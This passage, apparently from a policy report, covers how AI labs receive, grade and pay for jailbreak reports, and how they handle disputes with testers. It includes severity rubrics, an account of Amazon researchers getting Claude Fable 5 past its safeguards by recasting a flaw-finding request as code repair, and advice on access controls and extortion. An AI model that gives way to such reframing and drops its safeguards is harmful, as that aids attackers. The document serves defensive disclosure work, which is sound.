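Some reports never reach anyone who could act on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they knew on the right teams, which most researchers can't do. Google lets users report an answer as unlawful, but its form warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee action. By contrast, Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports day and night.

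Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some silence may be deliberate. Legal scholars have warned that a company documenting its model's risks may create evidence for a later negligence suit against it. This motive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that a lab has ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Silence would also give the lab limited protection, because the tester still has the original email and often an automatic reply proving it arrived.

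Staff can make honest mistakes when they try to reproduce a jailbreak. Anthropic pays nothing for a software flaw if the report isn't detailed enough for staff to reproduce it. That is a fair rule for software, which usually does the same thing every time, but a language model may refuse a prompt once and answer it on the next attempt. If a jailbreak works 20% of the time and staff try it five times, there is a 33% chance that they will see only refusals (0.8⁵). With 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. A lab that writes "we could not reproduce this" should therefore say how many times it tried.

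A useful explanation can be short enough to write in a few minutes, for example: "Your jailbreak worked in 14 of our 20 attempts. We graded it low because two older public models gave the same answer. If an expert would learn more from the answer you got, please tell us what." This gives the tester something specific to dispute. Greenberg's factory experiment suggests that a careful explanation can also reduce retaliation, even when the decision stays the same.

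A lab should ask the tester to check the fix, since they know the technique best. Otherwise the lab may mark a jailbreak as resolved when it still works, as a researcher says Anthropic did with Claude. Fixes can also be too broad. Moussouris complains about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop security staff from finding flaws in their own software. The tester is unlikely to notice this, so the lab also has to track how many harmless requests the fix blocks.

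### Why testers and labs disagree about severity

Slow replies annoy bug hunters more than anything else, but a lab can fix that by replying faster. Disagreements about severity are much harder to settle. Both sides can check when a report arrived and whether the prompt works, but whether the answers would really help a criminal is a matter of judgement, and the payment often depends on it.

Labs have a reason to grade reports low, since a serious jailbreak embarrasses them. Testers have the opposite incentive, since a high grade brings them more money and a better story. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that grades often follow rules testers can't read, and that a finding one lab treats as extremely serious may hardly interest another. A lab may be right to downgrade a report, but if its rules are secret, the tester can't tell whether it applied them fairly or just wanted to avoid embarrassment.

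Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in the summer of 2026. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. It scores 4 if the answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up an expert, with severe consequences. If it scores 0, grading stops and the finding is CJS-0.
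- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level, for example if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another open finding, but can't lower it. This rule protects testers less than it seems to, because Anthropic also chooses the scores.

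Anthropic's examples include a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration taken from common tutorials, rated CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Some invented scores show how much publication alone can add. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, and a tester privately reports a jailbreak that scores 2 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 3 for ease of weaponisation. The technique took months of specialist work and the tester has told nobody else, so discoverability is 0:

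2 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 7.

The tester then posts the prompt, and discoverability rises to 4:

2 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11.

The higher score makes sense as a measure of danger, because more people can now use the jailbreak, but it would be a bad basis for pay. A lab that tied its bounties to this score would offer more for a leaked jailbreak than for the same one kept secret. The lab should use discoverability only to decide how quickly to act, not to set the reward.

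Delay can lower a report's grade. Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of grading. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. If a lab leaves a report unread for six months while other models catch up, the grade may fall through no fault of the tester. When deciding payment, the lab should measure the gain against the tools that existed on the day the report arrived.

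### Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5

The most serious known dispute over a jailbreak's severity was between Anthropic, Amazon (one of its main investors) and the US government. It began with a report by Amazon researchers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. According to CyberScoop, internal and external red teams had tested the model for 1,000 hours, and Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

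The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic says that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Moussouris, who read the researchers' paper at Anthropic's request, gives more detail in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request. They then got it to help repair the code and, through several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

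Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat that it would not specify.

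Anthropic did not comply. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a jailbreak giving access to the abilities of a "cyberweapon" could hardly be minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

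Anthropic considered the finding minor. When it tested other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Moussouris went further and said the researchers had not bypassed the safeguards at all, because anyone defending software needs this kind of help.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Their support is better evidence about the export controls than about the finding, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic had also chosen her as a reviewer. But Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong evidence that the answers themselves gave attackers little they couldn't get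 elsewhere.

Anthropic graded the jailbreak by what it had produced, while officials seem to have worried about what the model could do if someone got further past its safeguards. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they were less capable than Mythos. If that was the concern, showing that Haiku could write the same code would not have answered it. Officials would have needed to know whether the technique could lead to anything worse, and Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities.

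The government may also have had other reasons. The news site Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, questioned whether the administration's hostility to the company had played a part.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, which CyberScoop describes as part of an agreement with the Commerce Department. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so users are inconvenienced by a fix for something Anthropic never considered dangerous.

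Amazon had billions invested in Anthropic, had no known complaint about how the company had treated it, and didn't publish the jailbreak. Its finding still led to two models going offline for more than two weeks, far more disruption than the Sora leak caused. A quick temporary block might have prevented this where polite emails would not, and so might a written assessment from someone both Anthropic and the government already trusted.

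An agreed severity scale would have been of limited help. Under Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if widely available models can already do the same, so Amazon's finding would probably have been rated CJS-0. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic proposed it after the dispute, and it supports Anthropic's side. Officials who cared about the model's hidden abilities would have had good reason to reject the rating. Anthropic's new promise to start blocking the most severe jailbreaks immediately wouldn't have covered Amazon's finding.

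### Publishing the rules

The easiest remedy is a published rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to be detailed enough for an expert in biosecurity or hacking to work out whether a report meets the lab's standard. Testers could then estimate a grade before spending three weeks on a jailbreak, and could point to the exact score they disagreed with. For biological weapons, though, readers might learn from a very detailed rubric which information is most useful, so a lab may have to show parts of it only to vetted testers.

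0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* shows how open a rubric can be. A jailbreak earns up to 2.5 points for the share of vendors it affects, 1.5 for the share of models, 3 for the share of subjects and 3 for the average fidelity of the answers. In its example, a jailbreak works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with fidelity of 80%:

1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4 = 6.95.

0DIN gives a jailbreak a higher score if it works on many companies' models. The same jailbreak may score lower on Anthropic's scale if those models give an attacker the same help. Two honest graders could therefore follow published rules and rank the same findings differently.

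The industry has not settled on a single severity scale for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed one in November. It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) warns that people may not trust a severity scale run by the companies whose models it grades. It favours an outside body such as OWASP, a non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The writer is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the concern about labs grading themselves is reasonable.

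Resilient Cyber also argues that security teams relied too heavily on CVSS scores, which ignore whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using the scores to set federal deadlines for fixes. Severity grades for jailbreaks have the same problem. A jailbreak matters much less on a customer-service chatbot than on an agent that can change a company's servers, so a lab should use the grade as one input when it decides what to fix first.

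### Appeals to someone independent

A rubric can't settle a disagreement about the facts, such as whether a chemist would learn anything new from an answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting an independent expert regrade disputed reports. The lab could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to include each such decision in published statistics, so the public could see if it kept overruling its experts.

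Having an expert review appeals needn't cost much. If 40 testers appeal in a year and an expert spends four hours on each case at $200 an hour, the total is $32,000, slightly less than Anthropic's top reward for a single universal jailbreak. Finding suitable experts is harder. They need to understand the subject and be trustworthy enough to handle dangerous answers, and they shouldn't depend on the lab for most of their income.

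The lab should appoint reviewers before there is a dispute. Anthropic brought in Moussouris during its conflict with the government. She had created bounty programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon, but Axios reports that the administration dismissed her as a "radical Democrat". She may have been right about the paper, but the administration had no reason to accept the verdict of someone Anthropic had picked. A standing panel that testers help to choose would be harder to dismiss.

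### A clearinghouse for all labs

An appeal helps with one lab's decision, but a jailbreak may affect several labs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an outside clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, vet the people who send them, and grade the findings by one standard. It would tell every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set an embargo, and help the tester publish once it ended. Labs would jointly pay for the bounties. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each developer took to fix them.

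This would solve problems a single lab can't, particularly for testers who don't know whom to contact. But its store of working jailbreaks would be a major target for thieves, and labs that paid for it could threaten to leave if they disliked the grades. Building it would take years, whereas a lab could publish a rubric next month.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done something similar for software security since 1988. It takes reports of flaws, contacts the affected companies, arranges embargoes and publishes advisories. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025, but did not notify X, then responsible for Grok, until 8 April. It published the report on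 25 April and thanked both finders by name.

This went fairly well for the testers, who got credit and a publication date about seven weeks after the first notices and didn't have to chase each company. The labs' response was less impressive. Of the seven companies listed, only DeepSeek had supplied a statement, in which it thanked the finder but called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's design. The advisory has none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. It also says that various companies gave statements and changed their services, so some may have fixed the problem without allowing CERT/CC to quote them.

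FLARE-AI, the universities' reporting tool, feeds into this process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it early-stage and say it depends on labs choosing to engage. The 2025 case suggests that a tester who uses it can expect a publication date but may not get an answer. The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking it to publish how much they share.

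The US government has also set up a clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle. In June, Axios expected it to handle jailbreak reports. When it launched in July, Moussouris described its job as coordinating scans, checking findings and prioritising fixes across open-source software and critical infrastructure. Anthropic has promised to take part. A government clearinghouse can make labs pay attention, but after June a lab might fear that reporting a minor jailbreak could get its model withdrawn. The clearinghouse would be better suited to receiving urgent warnings than to judging appeals.

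### When too many reports arrive

Triage staff could object that they can only meet these duties if reports are serious and few enough to handle. People can use language models to write plausible but worthless reports in seconds, and GitHub has already restructured its bounty because of such reports. No good public figures show how many jailbreak reports labs received in 2026, or how many were machine-written, but an invented example shows how quickly a small team could fall behind.

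Suppose one employee has 30 hours a week for triage and receives 120 reports. A first look takes five minutes each, or ten hours. Fifteen reports seem serious. Reproducing each one takes an hour and explaining the result takes 20 minutes, which uses the other 20 hours. If worthless reports push the total to 360, first looks alone take all 30 hours, and the testers who sent the 15 serious reports hear nothing, through no fault of their own.

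Labs have an advantage here over ordinary software companies because they can automatically rerun a submitted prompt on their own model. If the lab ran each prompt 20 times and 300 of the 360 never worked, the employee could look at the other 60 first, which would take five hours. The serious reports would still take 20 hours, leaving five hours to spot-check 60 of the 300 failures. These checks matter because automatic graders make mistakes and some jailbreaks need a long conversation. For the same reasons, the software should only sort the queue and never reject a report.

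A lab can also limit how many unanswered reports a new tester may have at once, with an exception for CBRN findings. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a similar standard for the flaws its own models find in other people's software. The company aims to have a person review each report, suggest a fix where possible and send reports at a pace the software's maintainers can manage. A lab could fairly ask testers who use AI to do the same.

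Even a one-person team can send an automatic receipt with a realistic date, read CBRN reports the same day, and write again if it is going to miss a deadline. It can give a reason for closing each report, even if only a sentence from a standard list, and save longer explanations and appeals for findings that staff have reproduced. It probably can't offer round-the-clock cover or argue by email with everyone it turns down.

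A lab should never mark a report as rejected because nobody had time to read it. Under the sample clauses, a tester may publish a non-CBRN finding 14 days after the lab decides it isn't a flaw, so a careless rejection could give someone permission to post a working jailbreak. Telling a tester after a month that the report hasn't been examined yet is embarrassing, but it is true and keeps the embargo in place.

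## Limiting access, ending engagements and responding to a threatened release

However well a lab handles reports, some testers will end up angry with it, and others will misuse their access without having a grievance. The lab can limit the damage by controlling what each tester can access and for how long. These controls work whatever the tester's motive, so the lab doesn't have to guess who might leak.

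### Access controls that don't depend on motive

| Measure | What it limits | What it costs honest testers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual credentials | Sharing of one login among a group, and doubt about who did what | Identity checks, and no borrowing a colleague's account |
| Expiry dates | Forgotten accounts that still work months later | Work stops if a renewal is late |
| Access limited to the task | How much one person can learn or take | They can't follow an unexpected lead |
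| Logging that testers know about | How long misuse goes unnoticed | Less privacy, and more caution about trying odd prompts |
| Prompt revocation | Further use after a breach or departure | A false alarm can ruin a week's work |

Expiry dates on testers' accounts probably give the most protection for the effort involved. Suppose 100 testers each work for six weeks in a year. Keeping their accounts open all year would give them a total of 36,500 days of access, while closing the accounts after six weeks would give them 4,200, almost 90% less. Expiry dates mostly protect against forgotten accounts and stolen logins, since a tester who plans to leak something can do it in the first week.

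Anthropic uses most of these measures for security professionals who want Claude with looser cyber safeguards. They mainly use it to test other software, not Claude itself, but they could share or misuse their access just as a red-teamer could. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide updated in October 2026, sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and bounty hunters, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
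- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but is taking longer because of high demand.
- Specialized Access covers authorised testing of systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target date.

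On Anthropic's developer console, Defense Access accepts only API keys (the credentials programs use to reach the model) that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will accept no API keys. Until then, a key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average. That is long enough to do harm, but much less than the two weeks or more that the Mythos group kept its access. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt.

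This also burdens honest users. An independent researcher can't go beyond the lowest tier, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. If a team on the console goes over its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can also withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal for someone who loses access. These rules are reasonable for tools that could be used to attack a power grid, but a lab that applied them to everyone would lose many of the hobbyists who find jailbreaks.

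The best reason to limit access at the start is that none of these measures can take back what a tester has already learned or saved. Once someone has worked out a jailbreak or seen how a model behaves without safeguards, closing their account only stops them from learning more. They may also have notes and saved answers on their own computer, and a lab that asks them to delete these usually can't check whether they did.

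### Ending an engagement

A fixed end date makes it easier to part on good terms, because a contract that runs out isn't a punishment. When a lab ends an engagement early, it should normally take four steps in this order:

1. Settle payment, credit and open reports. The lab pays for finished work, confirms how it will name the tester, and gives a date for a decision on each report it hasn't yet graded.
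2. Explain the decision, with enough detail for the tester to dispute it.
3. Name a contact for later findings. The tester may discover next month that an old jailbreak still works, and a named person is more likely to hear about it than a general inbox.
4. Close access, and confirm in writing which accounts have closed and which duties of secrecy continue.

If the lab prepares the payment and the explanation beforehand, it can do all this in an afternoon.

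Abdelhamid Naceri, the researcher behind the Windows exploits, describes a much worse departure from Microsoft, although Burnel relates only his side of it. He says that a meeting appeared in his calendar and that he realised a human-resources manager was there too. Several of his emails went unanswered before he got a written reason, by his account, and he then had a week to accept or refuse a settlement. He also says Microsoft would have given him a negative reference if he had asked for one. A lab could easily avoid all of this.

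When waiting could cause irreversible harm, a lab has to close a tester's access before it explains the decision. The clear cases are a stolen or shared login, evidence that a tester is copying material they don't need, and a threat from someone who can still use a model without safeguards. The lab should also close access first when it dismisses someone who can use such a model, since dismissal was the most common trigger in the Secret Service's study of sabotage. It should still explain itself the same day, say whether the suspension is a precaution or final, and pay what it owes. Closing access first achieves little when someone tests only the public model, because they can open another account.

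### Deadlines and extortion

A tester who writes "I will publish on 1 March" is usually setting a deadline for a fix and intends to publish whether or not the lab pays. An extortionist offers to keep quiet in return for money or another benefit they have no claim to. Legal definitions vary, so a lab should ask its lawyers before accusing anyone, but this distinction is good enough for deciding who should reply.

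Labs can easily see extortion where there is none. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that companies new to vulnerability disclosure sometimes react badly when a researcher just asks whether they pay bounties, because the question looks like a demand.

"Pay me the $5,000 you promised or I'll post the prompt" is hard to classify, because the lab may owe the money but the tester has attached a threat to the claim. The lab should judge the claim as if the message contained no threat, pay if it is valid, and say separately that it doesn't pay for silence. If someone with no valid claim demands $50,000, the lab should keep the messages, involve its lawyers and the police, and start work on a fix. It shouldn't pay, because the person would still have the jailbreak and could demand money again.

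### Responding before the deadline

Labs could get more warning of a public release by asking reporters whether they plan one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and vulnerabilities. Only CERT's and Google's forms asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or planned to do so soon, although people who receive reports called this information critical for deciding what to handle first.

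Once a lab knows that a tester intends to publish, it should do the following:

1. Confirm the finding. Staff should rerun the jailbreak on the current models the same day, even if they have already rejected it. An angry tester can still be right.
2. Start the fix without waiting for the dispute to end. A temporary block makes the threatened release much less dangerous, which also gives both sides time to talk.
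3. Assign someone who wasn't involved in the dispute. This person needs the power to overturn the earlier decision and approve a payment, or the tester will just get another polite email.
4. Settle what the lab owes, including credit and any reply it promised but never sent.
5. Offer a neutral intermediary whom the tester also accepts.
6. Agree a date, and put in writing what the tester will publish on it. For a CBRN finding, the agreement should cover only a general account.

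CERT/CC can act as the intermediary, but a lab should have a second one in mind. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, it may decline a valid report because the flaw isn't severe enough or because it lacks the time. If it accepts, it plans to publish 45 days after first trying to contact the company, or on another date it negotiates with the reporter. CBRN findings should go to a government body that can store them safely.

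The lab's earlier behaviour will affect whether it gets more time. CERT/CC regards an embargo as a courtesy to the company unless a binding agreement requires it. CERT/CC suggests extending it if the company has cooperated and can reasonably explain the delay. It considers a company unresponsive after two weeks of silence if an agreed date has passed, or after six weeks if no date was agreed. A lab that has ignored a tester for two months can still ask for an extension, but the tester has little reason to expect it to use the time well.

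### When the material is already public

Once a jailbreak is public, the lab and the tester have little reason to stay silent about it. CERT/CC advises everyone involved to end the embargo immediately and publish whatever guidance they have.

The lab should first contain the damage. It can block the prompt and obvious variations, search its logs to see who has used them, and suspend accounts that obtained dangerous answers. CERT/CC warns against trying to suppress information that is already public, because this often attracts more attention. That is good advice for a tester's complaint or a general description of the jailbreak, but a working CBRN prompt is different, because asking the website to remove it may reduce the number of people who see it, even if some copies survive.

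Next, the lab should send the details privately to other labs whose models may have the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when a flaw could plausibly affect both. Their tool, FLARE-AI, can send one report to many developers and coordinators without storing it centrally. Competitors can already read about the failure online, so any embarrassment is a weak reason not to tell them.

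In its public statement, the lab can name the affected model, describe the type of harm and say whether a fix is working. It shouldn't link to the post or explain which technique worked, since this would help more people find and use the jailbreak.

If the lab lost the report or graded it wrongly, it should say exactly that. The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash* quotes Microsoft's admission in June that "some interactions have fallen short". This was better than a blanket denial, but Microsoft didn't address Nightmare Eclipse's specific allegations, so outsiders couldn't tell which mistakes it was admitting.

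### Legal threats and account bans

Some people back down when a company threatens them. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 112 security researchers and journalists, about half of whom had received a legal threat. After such a threat, 63% did not retract or change their work, so the threats may have worked on up to 37%. Some retracted because their employer wanted to avoid a lawsuit, and others because they had no employer or lawyer to defend them. Legal threats may therefore work best on the people with the least support, who aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

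In the same survey, 44% of respondents, including some who had never received a threat, said that fear of threats had affected their work. Some respondents avoided threats by staying anonymous, which would make it harder for a lab to negotiate with them. Doe and Whittaker's sample wasn't random. The 44% also includes people worried about criminals, so the figure for legal threats alone could be lower.

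The 2017 paper *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, by Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, suggests that companies prefer to keep the option of legal action. For the study, four security researchers asked 75 companies for permission to test their products, and most of the companies either wouldn't discuss it or imposed significant restrictions. In a separate survey of more than 100 researchers, almost a quarter had experienced legal threats or action. Two people who had agreed to help with the study dropped out because they feared retaliation from companies. This is anecdotal, but it shows that fear can deter people even when no company has contacted them.

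Fear of legal action doesn't stop people from finding flaws, but it can change whether and how they report them. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* quotes the NTIA's conclusion, in a 2016 report, that this fear may cause researchers to "deviate from their default choices on disclosure". Most researchers report privately by default, so deviating would mean publishing the flaw or keeping quiet about it, and the lab would lose the private reports it most wants.

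A company can also lose its reporting channel more directly. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) describes how MIT researchers found flaws in the mobile voting app Voatz in 2020. The company denied the findings and removed legal protections for independent researchers. Some of those involved said it had reported one of the researchers to the FBI. HackerOne then removed Voatz from its bounty platform.

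Microsoft's reference to its Digital Crimes Unit may even have prompted other researchers to give Nightmare Eclipse more exploits. Two days later, he wrote that several researchers had contacted him and that some "just literally gave me free vulnerabilities", according to The Stack. He had an interest in appearing popular, so the claim needs some caution. Softer language didn't stop him either. Constantin reported that Nightmare Eclipse's next exploit came about nine days after Microsoft said it wouldn't pursue researchers. By then, a change of tone was probably far too little to end the dispute.

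Account bans have some of the same problems, but a lab can avoid the worst one by banning someone from its models while still accepting their reports. The ban notice should say that the person can still submit them. Microsoft was reported to have disabled Nightmare Eclipse's account, but it told The Record that it doesn't remove accounts from its researcher portal and couldn't confirm which account he meant. A clear notice would have helped settle who was right.

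CERT/CC doesn't recommend punishing people who seem to have leaked a flaw, although companies may choose whom to work with in future. It suggests that a gentle reminder may work better than punishment if a reporter broke the rules while finding a flaw. It also says that companies don't have to put up with aggression or abuse.

Legal action is still the right response to extortion, stolen model weights or an attempt to sell a jailbreak to criminals. It may also be justified when someone is about to post a working CBRN prompt and refuses every alternative, though the prompt could be online long before a court acts. Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, would reserve criminal accusations for cases of malice, harm and unlawful access. That seems about right for labs too, if they add cases involving CBRN material, which can cause terrible harm even when the person who posts it means well.

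### Whether concessions reward threats

The main argument against concessions is that they encourage other testers to make threats. Suppose a lab rejects 200 reports a year and pays one angry tester $10,000 to keep quiet. If ten others hear about it and demand the same amount, the lab faces $100,000 in new demands and ten more possible releases.

The lab can avoid most of this by giving a tester who threatens it exactly what it would give a polite tester with the same report. It can correct a wrong grade, for example, but it shouldn't pay a bonus for silence. It should also correct the same mistake for testers who never complained. But if staff only look at a rejected report again after a threat, testers will still learn that threats work, so the lab needs an appeals process that works for polite testers.

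There is little direct evidence on whether concessions prevent releases. When OpenAI reopened Adam Uzonyi's report and paid him, he kept working within the rules, but he had done so from the start. Naceri says Microsoft offered him €20,000 to settle and raised its offer twice. According to Burnel, Naceri now thinks refusing was a mistake. Those offers came well before his 2026 releases, so they don't show what happens when a company pays someone who is threatening it. They suggest that money may fail when the person mainly wants something else, as Naceri wanted to stay in Germany. Rising offers also give people a reason to hold out for more.

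Without a good comparison of the two approaches, a lab should normally correct its own mistakes first, because it can still call a lawyer the next day if that fails. A legal threat is much harder to withdraw, as Microsoft found when its clarification failed to end the dispute.

### From a rejected report to an agreed publication

Suppose a freelance tester called Owen finds a jailbreak that gets a coding model to write working exploits about one time in five. He tests under the sample clauses given earlier, which let him publish a non-CBRN finding 14 days after the lab rejects it.

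| Date | What happens | How it could have gone differently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Owen reports the jailbreak. | If he had used an address nobody reads, the lab would have had no warning at all. |
| 9 March | Staff try it five times, see only refusals and reject the report. | With 20 attempts, they would almost certainly have seen it work. |
| 10 March | He replies with a recording. Nobody answers because his contact is on leave. | A colleague covering the inbox could have ended the dispute here. |
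| 19 March | He writes that he will post the full prompt on 23 March. | If the lab had closed his account or sent a lawyer's letter, he might have posted it that night. If he had demanded $50,000 for silence, the lab would have had to treat it as extortion. |
| 20 March | A manager from another team has staff run it 50 times, and it works 11 times. Engineers add a temporary block. The manager withdraws the rejection, apologises and explains the mistake. | A manager without the power to change the grade could only have asked him to wait. |
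| 21 March | The lab pays him $4,000, the published rate for that grade. He still suspects that it is stalling. | An extra $10,000 would have told other testers that threats pay. |
| 22 March | Through an outside coordinator, they agree that he will publish a general account when the permanent fix works and full details 30 days later. | The coordinator could have declined the case. Without a firm date, he might have kept to 23 March. |
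| 23 March | The lab warns a second company, whose model has the same weakness. | Otherwise, his post would have exposed that company's model without warning. |
| 2 April | He tests the fix and finds a variation that gets around it. | If the lab hadn't asked him to retest, attackers might have found the variation first. |
| 6 April | The improved fix works. He publishes his general account, including the emails about the rejection. | If the lab had tried to remove the criticism, he could have decided that the agreement was worthless. |
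| 6 May | He publishes the full details. | If the second company had needed longer, the coordinator could have asked him for an extension. |

The lab's biggest mistake was its silence after 10 March, because Owen had sent the evidence it needed. He had a right to publish on 23 March, so the lab had to persuade him to wait.

If the jailbreak had produced instructions for a biological weapon, the terms would never have let Owen publish the prompt. In that case, the lab should have alerted the relevant government body on 19 March, as well as starting the fix, because he might have posted the prompt anyway.
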